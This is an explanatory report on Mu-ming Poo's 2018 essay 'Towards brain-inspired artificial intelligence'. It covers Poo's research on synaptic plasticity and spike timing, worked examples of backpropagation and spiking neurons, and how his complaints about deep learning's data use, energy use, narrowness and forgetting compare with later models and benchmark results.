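# Mu-ming Poo's essay "Towards brain-inspired artificial intelligence" (National Science Review, 2018)

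## The essay, its author and the ideas it assumes

"Towards brain-inspired artificial intelligence" is a short 2018 essay by the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo on what brain research can offer artificial intelligence (AI). It appeared in *National Science Review*, an English-language journal from China. Brain-inspired AI (类脑智能 in Chinese) means AI whose design borrows mechanisms from the brain without necessarily copying it in full.

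The essay is probably the single page 785 in the November issue (volume 5, issue 6). If so, it is an editorial rather than a research article, which would match the next issue, from January 2019, where a one-page item comes before the research highlights (National Science Review, 2019). The essay's text was not available for this report, so it is unclear whether the page introduced a group of papers or how it ordered its argument. Poo's views below come from his other statements, each given with its date.

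The nearest of these in time is a talk at a Beijing seminar in May 2017, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2017) reported. Poo said that AI should learn quickly, be versatile and use little energy. He granted that brains and AI systems both train on large amounts of data. But a brain builds its network as it learns, and its structure changes greatly over decades, while an AI system's learning structure stays static and needs a great deal of data and energy. He therefore suggested that the brain's ability to rewire itself, called plasticity, might hold the key to overcoming AI's current limits. The case for borrowing this mechanism depends on brains being economical because they rewire, which doesn't follow from the fact that they do both.

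### Poo's work and posts

Poo was born in Nanjing and grew up in Taiwan, where he took a degree in physics. He received a doctorate in biophysics from Johns Hopkins University in 1974, for which he measured how fast a light-sensitive protein drifts sideways in the membranes of frog photoreceptors. He then held posts at Irvine, Yale, Columbia, San Diego and Berkeley. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, he describes how his interest gradually moved from how proteins travel in a membrane to how they end up at a synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes signals to another, and then to how activity later changes the synapse.

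Two experiments from Poo's years at Columbia illustrate this work. In 1991 his student Yi-juan Lo took frog muscle cells in a dish, each connected to several nerve cells, and repeatedly stimulated one of those nerve cells. Its connection kept its strength, while those of the unstimulated cells weakened. Another student, Yang Dan, then replaced the stimulated nerve cell with pulses of acetylcholine, the chemical it would have released, and the other cells' connections still weakened. A connection was spared only if its nerve cell also fired within about 10 milliseconds of the pulses. That sensitivity to timing led Poo's laboratory to its later studies of spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a rule by which a connection strengthens or weakens according to which of its two cells fires first. In 2016 Poo received the Gruber Neuroscience Prize for his research on plasticity.

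Poo's second career was building research institutions. In 1998 the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state body that runs much of the country's basic research, invited him to inspect its neuroscience institutes, and he found conditions depressing. One Shanghai institute, founded by the leading figure of modern Chinese brain research, had only three laboratories left because most active scientists had gone abroad. Poo proposed a fresh start, and was founding director of the new Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai from 1999 to 2019. For the first decade he ran it on bimonthly trips from California. He required every laboratory to publish at least one paper every four years in one of seven leading international journals. Many Chinese colleagues thought this impossible, but according to Poo every laboratory did it. In 2018, the year the essay appeared, a team at the institute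 published the first cloning of macaque monkeys by the method that had produced Dolly the sheep.

By then Poo also led the Academy's Centre for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology, a consortium set up in 2015 with laboratories from more than 20 institutes and universities. He had organised the planning of the China Brain Project, a national programme that included brain-inspired AI as one strand. He was also executive associate editor of *National Science Review*, the journal that published the essay.

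Few people alive could write with more authority than Poo on how synapses change, but he was an informed outsider on what holds AI back, and he later turned to colleagues at the Academy's Institute of Automation for the engineering. He also had a stake in the argument. If AI needs mechanisms from the brain, then the consortium he led and the programme he had planned are good uses of public money. That does not make the argument wrong, and a person who believed it would naturally end up running such a programme. Given his expertise and his stake, it is reasonable to take his account of the biology more or less on trust, but to check his claims about what the brain can offer AI against what engineers have built.

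### Neurons, synapses and spikes

*A Synaptic Pruning-Based Spiking Neural Network for Hand-Written Digits Classification* describes the three main parts of a nerve cell, or neuron. Branches called dendrites take up signals from other neurons, the cell body combines them, and a long fibre called the axon carries the result to the cell's own synapses. The axon carries this signal as a spike, a brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulse. A stronger input makes the neuron fire sooner or more often but doesn't make the spikes bigger, so the timing and frequency of the spikes must carry the information.

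At most synapses the spike stops, and the axon releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect is the strength of the synapse. Synaptic plasticity is a lasting change in that strength caused by the neurons' activity. Neuroscientists call a lasting increase long-term potentiation and a lasting decrease long-term depression.

Brains also grow and remove connections, which is called structural plasticity. This is the part of Poo's 2017 comparison that had no counterpart in the AI systems he was describing. His early recordings suggest how quickly a new connection can start working. At Yale, his group held a muscle cell on the tip of a recording pipette and moved it against the growing end of a nerve fibre. Signals crossed at once and grew stronger over the first few minutes. Under the electron microscope, the contact had no distinctive structure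 until the usual anatomy of a synapse appeared some hours later. Poo points out that a developing brain may therefore have more working connections than an anatomist could identify.

### How an artificial network learns

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that corresponds to the strength of a synapse. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a simple rule to the total and passes the answer on. In the standard version, units pass on continuous numbers rather than spikes. Engineers arrange the units in layers, with "hidden" layers between an input layer and an output layer. Deep learning means training networks with many layers, usually on large amounts of data.

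Training means finding good weights, and the standard method is backpropagation. *Brain-inspired Predictive Coding Improves the Performance of Machine Challenging Tasks* describes it as comparing the network's output with the correct answer, sending the error back towards the front of the network, and updating the weights on the way. The hard part is working out how much each weight contributed to the error.

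The smallest network that shows this has one input, one hidden unit and one output unit in a row. Suppose both units pass positive totals on unchanged, as is common. The input is 2 and the first weight is 0.5, so the hidden unit produces 2 × 0.5 = 1. The second weight is 3, so the output is 1 × 3 = 3. The correct answer is 4, so the output is 1 too low.

Backpropagation starts from that error of 1 and works towards the input:

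- The second weight multiplied a value of 1, so its correction is 1 × 1 = 1.
- The error passes back through the second weight and becomes 1 × 3 = 3 at the hidden unit.
- The first weight multiplied an input of 2, so its correction is 3 × 2 = 6.

The first weight gets the larger correction because changing it affects the output more. A small change in it is multiplied by 2 and then by 3 before it reaches the output. In calculus terms, each correction is the negative derivative of half the squared error with respect to that weight. Applying the corrections in full would overshoot badly, so training applies only a small fraction, here one hundredth. The weights become 0.56 and 3.01. The same input now gives 2 × 0.56 × 3.01, or about 3.37, and the error falls from 1 to about 0.63. Real training adjusts millions of weights this way, over a very large number of examples.

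The engineer decides which units connect before training begins, and training only adjusts the strength of those connections. This is presumably what Poo meant in 2017 by a static structure.

The example also shows why neuroscientists doubted that a brain could learn this way. To correct the first weight, the method needed the value of the second, the 3 on a connection further along, and an error known only at the output. A real synapse responds to what happens at or near it, and neurons have no obvious way to keep copies of one another's synaptic strengths for use on a return path. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, made the related objection in 1989 that signals in a neuron run only from the dendrites to the axon.

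Lillicrap and colleagues found that networks could still learn without an exact copy, using fixed random numbers as the weights on the return path. Liao and colleagues found that the signs mattered most, and that networks performed as well as or better than with an exact copy when the return weights had the same signs as the forward ones. In the example, replacing the return weight of 3 with 1 would reduce the first weight's correction from 6 to 2, which would still raise the weight. A return weight of −1 would lower it, which would at first increase the error. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, a review from 2019, still treats how a brain could implement the algorithm as an open question.

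With Crick's remark in mind, Poo's San Diego laboratory recorded from three or more connected neurons at once, in a dish, to see whether a change at one synapse would spread to others. When a synapse weakened, the weakening spread back through the sending neuron to other synapses that neuron received or made. Strengthening spread in the same way, and neither spread forwards. Years later, Poo's group saw the effect in living animals, where it spread from the brain's visual centre back along the optic nerve to the retina. Poo writes that he deliberately named the effect "backpropagation", that AI researchers took no notice, and that its role in the brain remains unclear.

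The name overstates the resemblance to the backpropagation algorithm. When a neuron's output synapse strengthens or weakens, a matching change spreads back through the neuron, whereas the algorithm sends back an error, measured against a correct answer, and works out a separate share for every weight. The finding still answers the narrow form of Crick's objection, since a change involved in learning does move against the direction of the spikes. It also shows that by 2018 Poo had been trying to interest AI researchers in synapses for about twenty years.

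Backpropagation could be impossible for neurons and still be an excellent method for computers. The engineering objection is that it takes a lot of computation. *Large language models and brain-inspired general intelligence* (2023) raises this objection and adds that learning rules drawn from synaptic plasticity could improve backpropagation or even replace it.

### AI in 2018

Poo was writing about an earlier period of AI. Deep learning had taken over image recognition after a deep network won the field's main annual contest by a wide margin in 2012. By 2015, the best networks made fewer errors on that contest's test than the usual estimate for a person. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In May 2017, the month of Poo's Beijing talk, it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen, China. DeepMind had also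 built a network with a separate memory that could plan a route on the London Underground using a map it had never seen before.

Brain researchers were following this work closely, and not only because they might contribute ideas to it. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* notes that networks trained to classify images or to navigate had developed internal responses much like those in the brain areas that do the same jobs, including those of grid cells, neurons that help an animal track its location. Backpropagation had produced these responses without anyone copying them from a brain. This counts against the view that AI must borrow the brain's own learning rules, but it also suggested that researchers in the two fields could learn more from each other than Crick's objection implied.

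Most of these systems could do only one kind of task. AlphaGo, for example, could not label a photograph. Large language models, which are very large networks trained to predict text, were just beginning. OpenAI described its first GPT model in June 2018, and Google described its BERT model in October. Both were tools for researchers, who usually retrained them for each new task. ChatGPT brought general-purpose language models to the public four years later.

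## What the essay says deep learning lacks

Poo's remarks at the 2017 Beijing seminar left his audience to fill in some of the steps. In full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Brains learn from few examples, handle many kinds of task and use little power.
2. Deep networks need a great deal of data and energy, do one kind of task each and keep a fixed structure.
3. Brains do better because they have mechanisms the networks lack, above all the ability to rewire themselves.
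4. AI should therefore borrow those mechanisms.

Another speaker at the seminar, the biophysicist Guo Aike, made the complaint about narrowness more clearly. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences report, Guo said that machines excel at games with clear rules and goals but struggle where many variables change. Yu Shan (2016), a researcher at Poo's centre, had already named two bottlenecks in *从脑网络到人工智能* ("From brain networks to artificial intelligence"): computers used too much energy and were poor at things people find easy, such as language and complex scenes. All of this was a fair description of AI in 2017.

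### How little data a brain needs

People can learn some things from very few examples. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a DeepMind review by Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, cites a test in which a person sees one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and then has to pick out other examples of it. People do this well, but it was hard for the AI systems of the time.

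By a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. At perhaps three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as the child hears.

An obvious objection is that a child does not start from nothing and takes in far more than words. In 2024 Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, calculated that a four-year-old has taken in over a thousand trillion bytes through the optic nerves, about fifty times the text used to train the largest language models of the day. He based this on about 16,000 waking hours at about 20 megabytes a second. By this count, the brain needs more data than the models do.

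But most visual input is repetitive, and children born blind learn to speak fluently without any. The volume of visual data therefore can't be the main reason children learn language so easily.

The genome can pass on very little of the training that evolution provides, even though hundreds of millions of years of selection look a lot like a very long training run. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each come to 750 megabytes. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each fill 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much. A brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, and the genome has no room to list their strengths. Parents can pass on a compact plan for which cells connect and how those connections change with use, but not a trained network. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador named this limit the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019.

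This reply supports Poo, because the plan and the rules of change are just what he wanted AI to borrow. But a full comparison of the resources needed to make the two kinds of system has to include what evolution used to produce the plan. The narrower claim that holds up is that a person, given a newborn's starting point, learns language from far less of it than any large model has needed.

### Versatility and unfamiliar tasks

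The complaint that deep learning is narrow is out of date. A single large language model (LLM) now translates, writes software and describes photographs. It also learns from examples in its prompt. If a user writes that "blick" means red and "dax" means cube, then asks for a drawing of a blick dax, the model draws a red cube. The examples change the network's activity, and therefore its answer, without changing any of its weights.

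An LLM in use can learn something new in seconds, even though its structure is as static as that of the networks Poo described in 2017. This matters more for his argument than the range of tasks does, because quick learning evidently doesn't require rewiring.

An invented word for "red" is an easy case, since the model already has the concept. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces a much harder benchmark of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The designers kept out words, numbers and cultural symbols, and avoided making the games similar to existing ones. The score compares how many moves a player needs when it first encounters a game with how many people need, so blind trial and error scores badly. People could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored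 below 1% in March 2026.

Scores then rose quickly. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives verified scores on non-public games of 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's own harness, the software that passes the game to the model and keeps its notes. With a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the adapted harness by December. The winner of that year's open competition, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% with a system that anyone can run offline.

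Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% to the software around the model. That seems only half right. The adapted harness contains no knowledge of the games. It keeps the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had found in July that these two changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, but few people would conclude that the person's intelligence lay in their memory.

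Zeng and colleagues went further with their own harness, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan its moves. With this harness, Anthropic's Claude models scored 99% on the public games, again without any change to their weights. Some of the general rise in scores may come from training on the public games, which developers have had since March. Even so, a network with fixed connections now learns unfamiliar tasks from little experience, and in fewer moves than most people. Critics in 2017 thought this ability was the furthest away.

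A model can make fewer moves without doing less work, because the benchmark counts only moves that affect the game and doesn't limit reasoning between them. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000.

### Energy

A brain runs on about 20 watts. Over 20 years, or roughly 175,000 hours, it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours. Few developers publish comparable figures for their best models, but Meta did for Llama 3.1. Training the largest version took 30.84 million chip-hours on chips rated at 700 watts. At that power, the training used about 21,600 megawatt-hours, enough to run about 6,000 brains for 20 years.

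Once in use, however, the model can take less energy than a person to write the same answer. MIT Technology Review estimated in 2025 that it needed about 6,700 joules for a typical response, including cooling. A brain uses that much in five to six minutes, and a person might take half an hour to write the answer.

*Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* objects to comparing the energy use of an AI service with millions of users to that of a single brain, and suggests measuring consumption per person. If a million people use Llama 3.1, each person's share of the training energy is 21.6 kilowatt-hours, the amount a brain uses in 45 days.

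The training figure assumes the chips drew their full rated power, but it omits cooling, other equipment, and earlier experiments and failed runs. The brain figure omits the rest of the body, which would make it about five times as large, as well as teachers and evolution. Newer models that reason at length use far more energy per answer than the typical response counted here. The model and the 20-year-old also end up with different abilities, since the model has read more than anyone could in a thousand lifetimes and the 20-year-old can cook a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen.

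Poo's complaint therefore holds for training a network but is doubtful for using one. Even in training, ordinary engineering has narrowed the gap. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.79 million chip-hours, a little under a tenth of what the largest Llama 3.1 model took on similar chips. V3 did about as well as that model on most tests. DeepSeek reduced the training time largely by using only a small part of the network for each token and by doing arithmetic with fewer digits.

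### Learning after training

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. What the model learns from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends, unless the surrounding software saves it as notes and feeds them back. Further training does change the weights, but training on new material alone tends to overwrite the old, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Hassabis and colleagues explain that this happens because the weights that suited the first task change to suit the second. *Machine Memory Intelligence* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still lists it among the main faults of large models, along with their need for large amounts of data and computing power.

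Saved notes help, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show, but they suit facts and rules better than skill. After a month of practice, a chess player sees good moves without consulting anything, while a model with a month of notes has to reread them each time. Of Poo's complaints, this one holds up best today and is the closest to his own research on how synapses change.

### Scale as a rival explanation

Several of the shortcomings of 2017 disappeared before anyone supplied the missing brain mechanisms, which suggests that the lack of those mechanisms did not cause them. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, developers kept the same basic design, the Transformer, from 2019 to 2024 and improved their models with more data and computing power. After that, the largest gains came from having models reason at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 and o3 did. Size alone was not enough, and models without the reasoning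 step still do poorly on the foundation's first benchmark, from 2019, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. But the reasoning step did not come from the study of synapses. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2022) had already observed in *How far is brain-inspired artificial intelligence away from brain?* that AI had reached remarkable performance with little dependence on neuroscience.

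This explains well how AI stopped being narrow, but it does almost nothing to answer the complaints about data and energy, because scaling improves ability by using more of both. Some of the people who built deep learning also think neuroscience can contribute more to AI. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023), which calls for more research joining the two fields.

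The energy gap may also have a cause other than static structure. Ordinary chips keep memory and processing apart and spend much of their energy moving data between them. If most of the energy goes there, a network that rewired itself would waste just as much on the same chips. *脑科学与类脑研究概述* (2016), an overview of brain science and brain-inspired research that Poo wrote with two colleagues, presents brain science as a way past the limits of traditional computer architecture.

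In his 2019 lecture *脑科学研究的三大发展方向* ("Three directions for brain research"), Poo said that neuroscientists understand well how single nerve cells process information but know very little about the brain's network as a whole. With so little known about the network, it is hard to be confident about which mechanism makes the brain efficient. Rewiring is a reasonable candidate, but so are the chemistry of synapses, the sparing use of spikes and the plan in the genome.

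### Borrowing functions or borrowing mechanisms

Hassabis and colleagues published their review two months after Poo's talk and agreed with him about the goal. They argued that the space of possible designs for general intelligence is vast and that the human brain is the only proof that any of them works, so it makes sense to study it. They also argued that neuroscience can give engineers a reason to persist with an AI method that is performing poorly, if the brain turns out to use it.

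Hassabis and colleagues differed from Poo over what AI should borrow from the brain. The neuroscientist David Marr had distinguished what a system is for, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. They wanted to borrow the purposes and procedures, and thought the physical parts less relevant. For them, biological plausibility was "a guide, not a strict requirement". The features Poo suggests borrowing, which range from spikes to the growth of new connections, are mostly physical parts.

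Successive moments of a video game look almost the same, and a network that learns from them in order becomes unstable. DeepMind's Atari-playing program therefore stored past moments and trained on random selections of them. The idea came from a theory of memory in which the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records an event after one exposure and later replays it to the cortex, which learns slowly. The engineers copied this division of labour but did not model the hippocampus's cells.

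Attention has had a much larger effect. Primates look at a scene piece by piece instead of processing all of it equally, and Hassabis and colleagues credit this with inspiring networks that select which part of an image, or of their own memory, to use next. The Transformer also relies on a mechanism called attention, though it only loosely resembles attention in animals. Neuroscience therefore played some part in the rise of LLMs, but it contributed the idea of what attention does, not how the brain does it. In *Crossing the Cleft*, Chance, Aimone and colleagues (2020) saw the same pattern more widely, with AI drawing on abstract accounts of what the mind does while neuroscience moved further into mechanisms.

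The DeepMind review contains the best case for Poo's level of detail. When an animal learns a task, some of its synapses enlarge and become harder to change, and they stay that way for months while it learns other things. When experimenters reversed the enlargement, the animal forgot the task. These findings helped inspire an algorithm called elastic weight consolidation, which pulls each weight toward its old value, and pulls harder on weights that mattered more to the earlier task.

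In the simplest version, the penalty for changing a weight is half its importance times the square of the change. Changing a weight of importance 10 by 0.5 gives a penalty of ½ × 10 × 0.25 = 1.25, while the same change to a weight of importance 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.0125. Training on a new task therefore barely changes the first weight and mostly adjusts the second.

Here a finding about individual synapses led to a working method, the kind of result Poo hoped for. The engineers applied it to an ordinary network with fixed connections, trained by backpropagation. They needed only the principle that important connections should resist change, not the details of how a synapse enlarges. Hassabis and colleagues expected the algorithm to support continual learning at large scale, but large models still forget earlier learning when trained on new material.

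## The brain mechanisms proposed: spikes, plasticity and circuits

Poo has given two overlapping lists of what AI should borrow from the brain. In 2023 he and Bo Xu, of the Academy's Institute of Automation, suggested more varied neurons, more selective connections, learning rules taken from synapses, and spiking neural networks, whose units communicate with timed pulses instead of continuous numbers. In a 2025 lecture, *脑科学与类脑人工智能* ("Brain science and brain-inspired AI"), Poo listed five directions: diverse neuron types, selective feedback and lateral links, wiring that changes with activity, consolidation and erasure of memories, and modular organisation. By then, spiking networks had become the framework for building all five.

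The lists differ most on learning. The 2023 article, *Large language models and brain-inspired general intelligence*, suggested looking for a replacement for backpropagation, but this is not among the five directions in the later lecture's abstract. The later list makes rewiring a separate item and adds erasure.

### Spikes

A neuron's membrane holds a voltage. Incoming signals raise it, charge leaks away, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. The standard simplified model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, describes the voltage V between spikes as

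τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

Here V_rest is the resting voltage, I is the input current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ is the time constant, which sets how fast charge leaks.

For example, a model neuron might have a resting voltage of −70 millivolts (mV), a threshold of −50 mV, a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a steady input with RI = 30 mV. Its voltage rises towards −40 mV along the curve V = −70 + 30(1 − e^(−t/20)). It crosses −50 mV when e^(−t/20) = 1/3, which is at 20 × ln 3, or about 22 milliseconds. The neuron fires, the model resets the voltage to −70 mV, and the cycle repeats about 45 times a second. Doubling the input shortens the time to threshold to about 8 milliseconds. With half the original input, the voltage levels off at −55 mV and the neuron never fires.

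The leak also makes timing matter. Suppose two brief inputs each raise the voltage by 12 mV, which together is enough for a spike. The effect of the first input fades with time, so the neuron fires only if the two arrive within about 8 milliseconds of each other. Without a leak, it would fire however far apart they were.

The expected benefit for AI is lower energy use. A spiking unit computes nothing when it receives no spikes, and because every spike is the same size, it can add a weight where an ordinary unit would have to multiply by it. It is less clear that spikes would make a network more capable. Grossberg (2025) argues in *Spiking Neural Models of Neurons and Networks* that brain models with continuous activity can be converted to spiking models without losing explanatory power, provided their cells obey the equations for a real membrane. He adds that the spiking versions often explain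 more, but much of what these models do evidently doesn't depend on individual spikes.

### Plasticity

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. The simplest mathematical version is Δw = ηxy, where x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, η is a small learning rate and Δw is the change in the connection's strength, or weight. The popular version is "neurons that fire together wire together", which *Non-Hebbian spike-timing-dependent plasticity in cerebellar circuits* credits to the neurobiologist Carla Shatz. Both versions leave out the causal part of Hebb's idea, which depends on the order of firing, since a neuron that fires just after another cannot have helped to make it fire.

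Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) restores the order. If Δt is the time from the sending neuron's spike to the receiving neuron's, then

- Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) when Δt is positive
- Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) when Δt is negative

If both amplitudes are 1% and both time constants are 20 milliseconds, a connection strengthens by 1% × e^(−0.5), or 0.61%, when the receiving neuron fires 10 milliseconds after the sender, and weakens by the same amount when it fires 10 milliseconds before. At a gap of 40 milliseconds, either change is 0.14%.

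In *Synaptic Modifications in Cultured Hippocampal Neurons* (1998), Bi and Poo measured the curve in real neurons. They grew neurons from the hippocampus of rat embryos in a dish for one to two weeks and recorded from connected cells. To change a connection, they made the sending neuron fire 60 times, once a second. Where necessary, they also injected current into the receiving neuron so that it fired at a chosen moment before or after each signal arrived.

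When the receiving neuron fired up to 15 milliseconds after the signal, 13 of 14 connections strengthened. Bi and Poo measured an average gain of 48% 20 to 30 minutes later. When the neuron fired 3 to 30 milliseconds before the signal, 12 connections weakened by an average of 18%. Gaps of more than about 20 milliseconds in either direction had almost no effect.

The worked example produces changes of roughly the right size. Sixty pairings at +10 milliseconds compound to a 44% increase, and sixty at −10 milliseconds to a 31% decrease. The decrease is too large, although some of the gaps in the experiment were long enough to dilute the average. Modellers often use unequal curves, and *Synchronization and Inter-Layer Interactions of Noise-Driven Neural Networks* gives time constants of 17 milliseconds for strengthening and 34 for weakening.

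Both effects disappeared when Bi and Poo blocked the NMDA receptor, a channel in the receiving neuron. The channel opens fully only when the sending neuron's chemical has bound to it and the receiving neuron's voltage is already raised, so it can detect that the two neurons were active together.

The effect of spike timing varies between connections, so an engineer who wants to copy the brain's rule has to choose which version to copy. In Bi and Poo's experiments, only fairly weak connections strengthened, and connections onto inhibitory neurons didn't change. They also cite work on an electric fish in which spike order has the opposite effect.

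STDP uses only the times of two spikes, both available at the synapse, so it takes little computation but can't train a deep network by itself. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a wolf "dog". A connection near the input carried a signal about the shape of an ear, and its two neurons fired in the right order. STDP strengthens that connection whether the label was right or wrong, because the error appears many layers later. Working out which connections contributed to the error is the credit assignment problem, which, according to Quanta Magazine, backpropagation solved for machines.

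One remedy is to broadcast a signal such as dopamine to every synapse when the result is good or bad. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* reports that learning this way is slow and doesn't scale with network size. Someone who nudges a single weight can keep the change if the score improves, but after nudging a million at once, they have only one score for the combined effect, and most of the nudges were irrelevant or harmful.

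Better local learning rules exist. Ororbia (2024), in *Contrastive signal–dependent plasticity*, trained spiking networks with a rule that needs no separate feedback connections. It consistently outperformed other biologically plausible methods, though these are easier to beat than backpropagation.

### Circuits and memory

Some neurons excite the cells they connect to and others inhibit them, and there are many kinds of each. *Distinct synaptic properties of perisomatic inhibitory cell types* compared three kinds of inhibitory cell that connect to the same kind of excitatory neuron in the mouse hippocampus, and found that their signals differed in strength, reliability, delay and duration. Every unit in a layer of an ordinary artificial network applies the same rule, whereas a more brain-like network would give units different thresholds, leak rates or roles, and use inhibition to keep most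 of them inactive. There is some evidence that variety helps. In 2021 Nicolas Perez-Nieves and colleagues found that spiking networks with varied time constants learned better, mostly on tasks where timing matters, such as recognising speech.

Signals in the brain also travel from later areas back to earlier ones, and sideways between neighbours. This lets a guess about a whole scene help interpret a blurred part of it. The AI version is a recurrent network, in which units receive the results of earlier steps. Recurrent networks were standard for language until Transformers began to replace them in 2017, largely because a Transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, while a recurrent network needs the result of each step before it can start the next. Feedback therefore has to improve a model enough to justify slower training, which may be a good reason to make it as selective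 as Poo suggests.

An ordinary network can already imitate rewiring, the mechanism Poo emphasised in 2017, because a weight of zero is the same as no connection and training can move a weight to or from zero. But a network that actually grows connections does not need to store a weight for every possible one. In a brain of 86 billion neurons, one weight for every ordered pair would mean about 7 × 10²¹ weights, tens of millions of times the number of synapses.

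Yan, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation With Sparsity Regularization for Spiking Neural Network Learning*, built a network that prunes and grows connections as it trains. Which connections it prunes or grows depends partly on their weights and partly on their gradients, the quantities backpropagation uses to correct weights. So structural plasticity works in AI, though here it supplements backpropagation. The computation saved by pruning is also hard to realize on today's chips, which are fastest when multiplying full, regular blocks of numbers.

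Borrowing from the brain could help AI most with memory, since AI still learns poorly after training. In the brain, a new memory begins as a temporary change, and only some of these changes last. Xu and Poo suggested rules that set how stable each weight change should be. A simple version would give each connection two weights, one that changes quickly and fades within hours, and one that changes slowly and only when the quick one keeps moving in the same direction. A model could then learn from a day's work without every conversation permanently changing it. Erasure matters because a network that protects everything it has learned, as elastic weight consolidation tends to, eventually runs short of weights that are free to change.

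Of these directions, AI developers have taken modular organisation furthest. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several sub-networks, and a small router picks which of them process each token. DeepSeek's V3 works this way, so it uses only a small part of its network for each token. Developers adopted the design mainly to save computation, and the sub-networks, or "experts", rarely divide the work as neatly as the brain's areas for vision and movement do.

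### Self-backpropagation

The most direct test of Poo's own biological findings in AI is an algorithm that he, Xu and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2021. It uses the effect Poo found in San Diego, in which a change at a neuron's output synapses spreads back to its input synapses.

*Emotional brain network decoded by biological spiking neural network*, which reuses the method, describes how it works in a three-layer network. Spikes pass from the input layer through a hidden layer of excitatory and inhibitory neurons to the output layer. During training, a teaching signal drives the output neurons towards the correct answer, and STDP changes the synapses between the hidden and output layers. Part of each change then passes back through the hidden neuron to its input synapses, so the network doesn't have to calculate a separate error for each of them. The proportion passed back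 is different for strengthening and weakening.

Poo's group tested this on three standard tasks: recognising handwritten digits, pronouncing English words and recognising hand gestures. It markedly reduced computation and left accuracy about the same. It also worked in ordinary networks, where backpropagation changed the weights at the output neurons and the shortcut carried those changes to some upstream connections.

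This result supports Poo's programme, because a finding about synapses saved work in AI. It doesn't solve credit assignment, though, because a hidden neuron's inputs receive the same kind of change as its outputs, whether or not those inputs contributed to the error. That approximation is evidently good enough for a network with one hidden layer and a teaching signal next to it. In a network with a hundred layers, the inaccuracy would probably grow with each step back, and results from three small tasks can't show whether the network would still learn.

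The same group's 2023 follow-up added a signal modelled on neuromodulators, brain chemicals that act on many synapses at once. This reduced catastrophic forgetting on five continual-learning tests, again with little computation.

### Spiking language models

Xu's institute has since applied spikes to language models. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) converted Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using about 150 billion tokens of further training, roughly 2% of what training from scratch would take. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, their 7-billion-weight version scored 65.8, against 74.2 for the original. A 76-billion-weight version scored 73.6, against 75.3 for the original in that comparison. However, the larger version uses 12 billion weights for each token, more than the original has in total.

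Those scores are for the models without spikes. Adding spikes and storing the weights as 8-bit numbers lowered average scores by about another 2%.

The spikes are simpler than a neuron's. Suppose a unit's value is 2.6 and the threshold, which the model sets from the average size of the surrounding values, is 0.5. Dividing the value by the threshold gives 5.2, which rounds to 5. In binary, 5 is 101, so the unit sends a spike, a pause and a spike, worth 4, 0 and 1. The next layer can then add the weight once as it is and once multiplied by 4, which in binary is only a shift. Pan and colleagues found that units sent 1.13 spikes on average and that 18.4% sent none.

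They dropped the leak because it made large models unstable and harder to train. Without it, the unit no longer detects whether two inputs arrive close together. The timing of a spike now only indicates its binary digit, and on an ordinary chip the model skips the spikes and uses the whole number, 5. The model keeps little of the biology beyond a way to write rounded numbers so that zeros require no computation.

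Spikes could still be useful for saving energy. By their estimate, one multiply-and-add takes 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in the usual 16-bit arithmetic, 0.23 in 8-bit arithmetic and 0.034 with spikes. That is a total saving of 97.7%, but most of it comes from moving to 8 bits, which doesn't require spikes. The estimate also assumes idealised hardware and leaves out the energy used to fetch weights from memory. A chip can skip fetching weights only for silent units, which saves closer to 18% of that energy.

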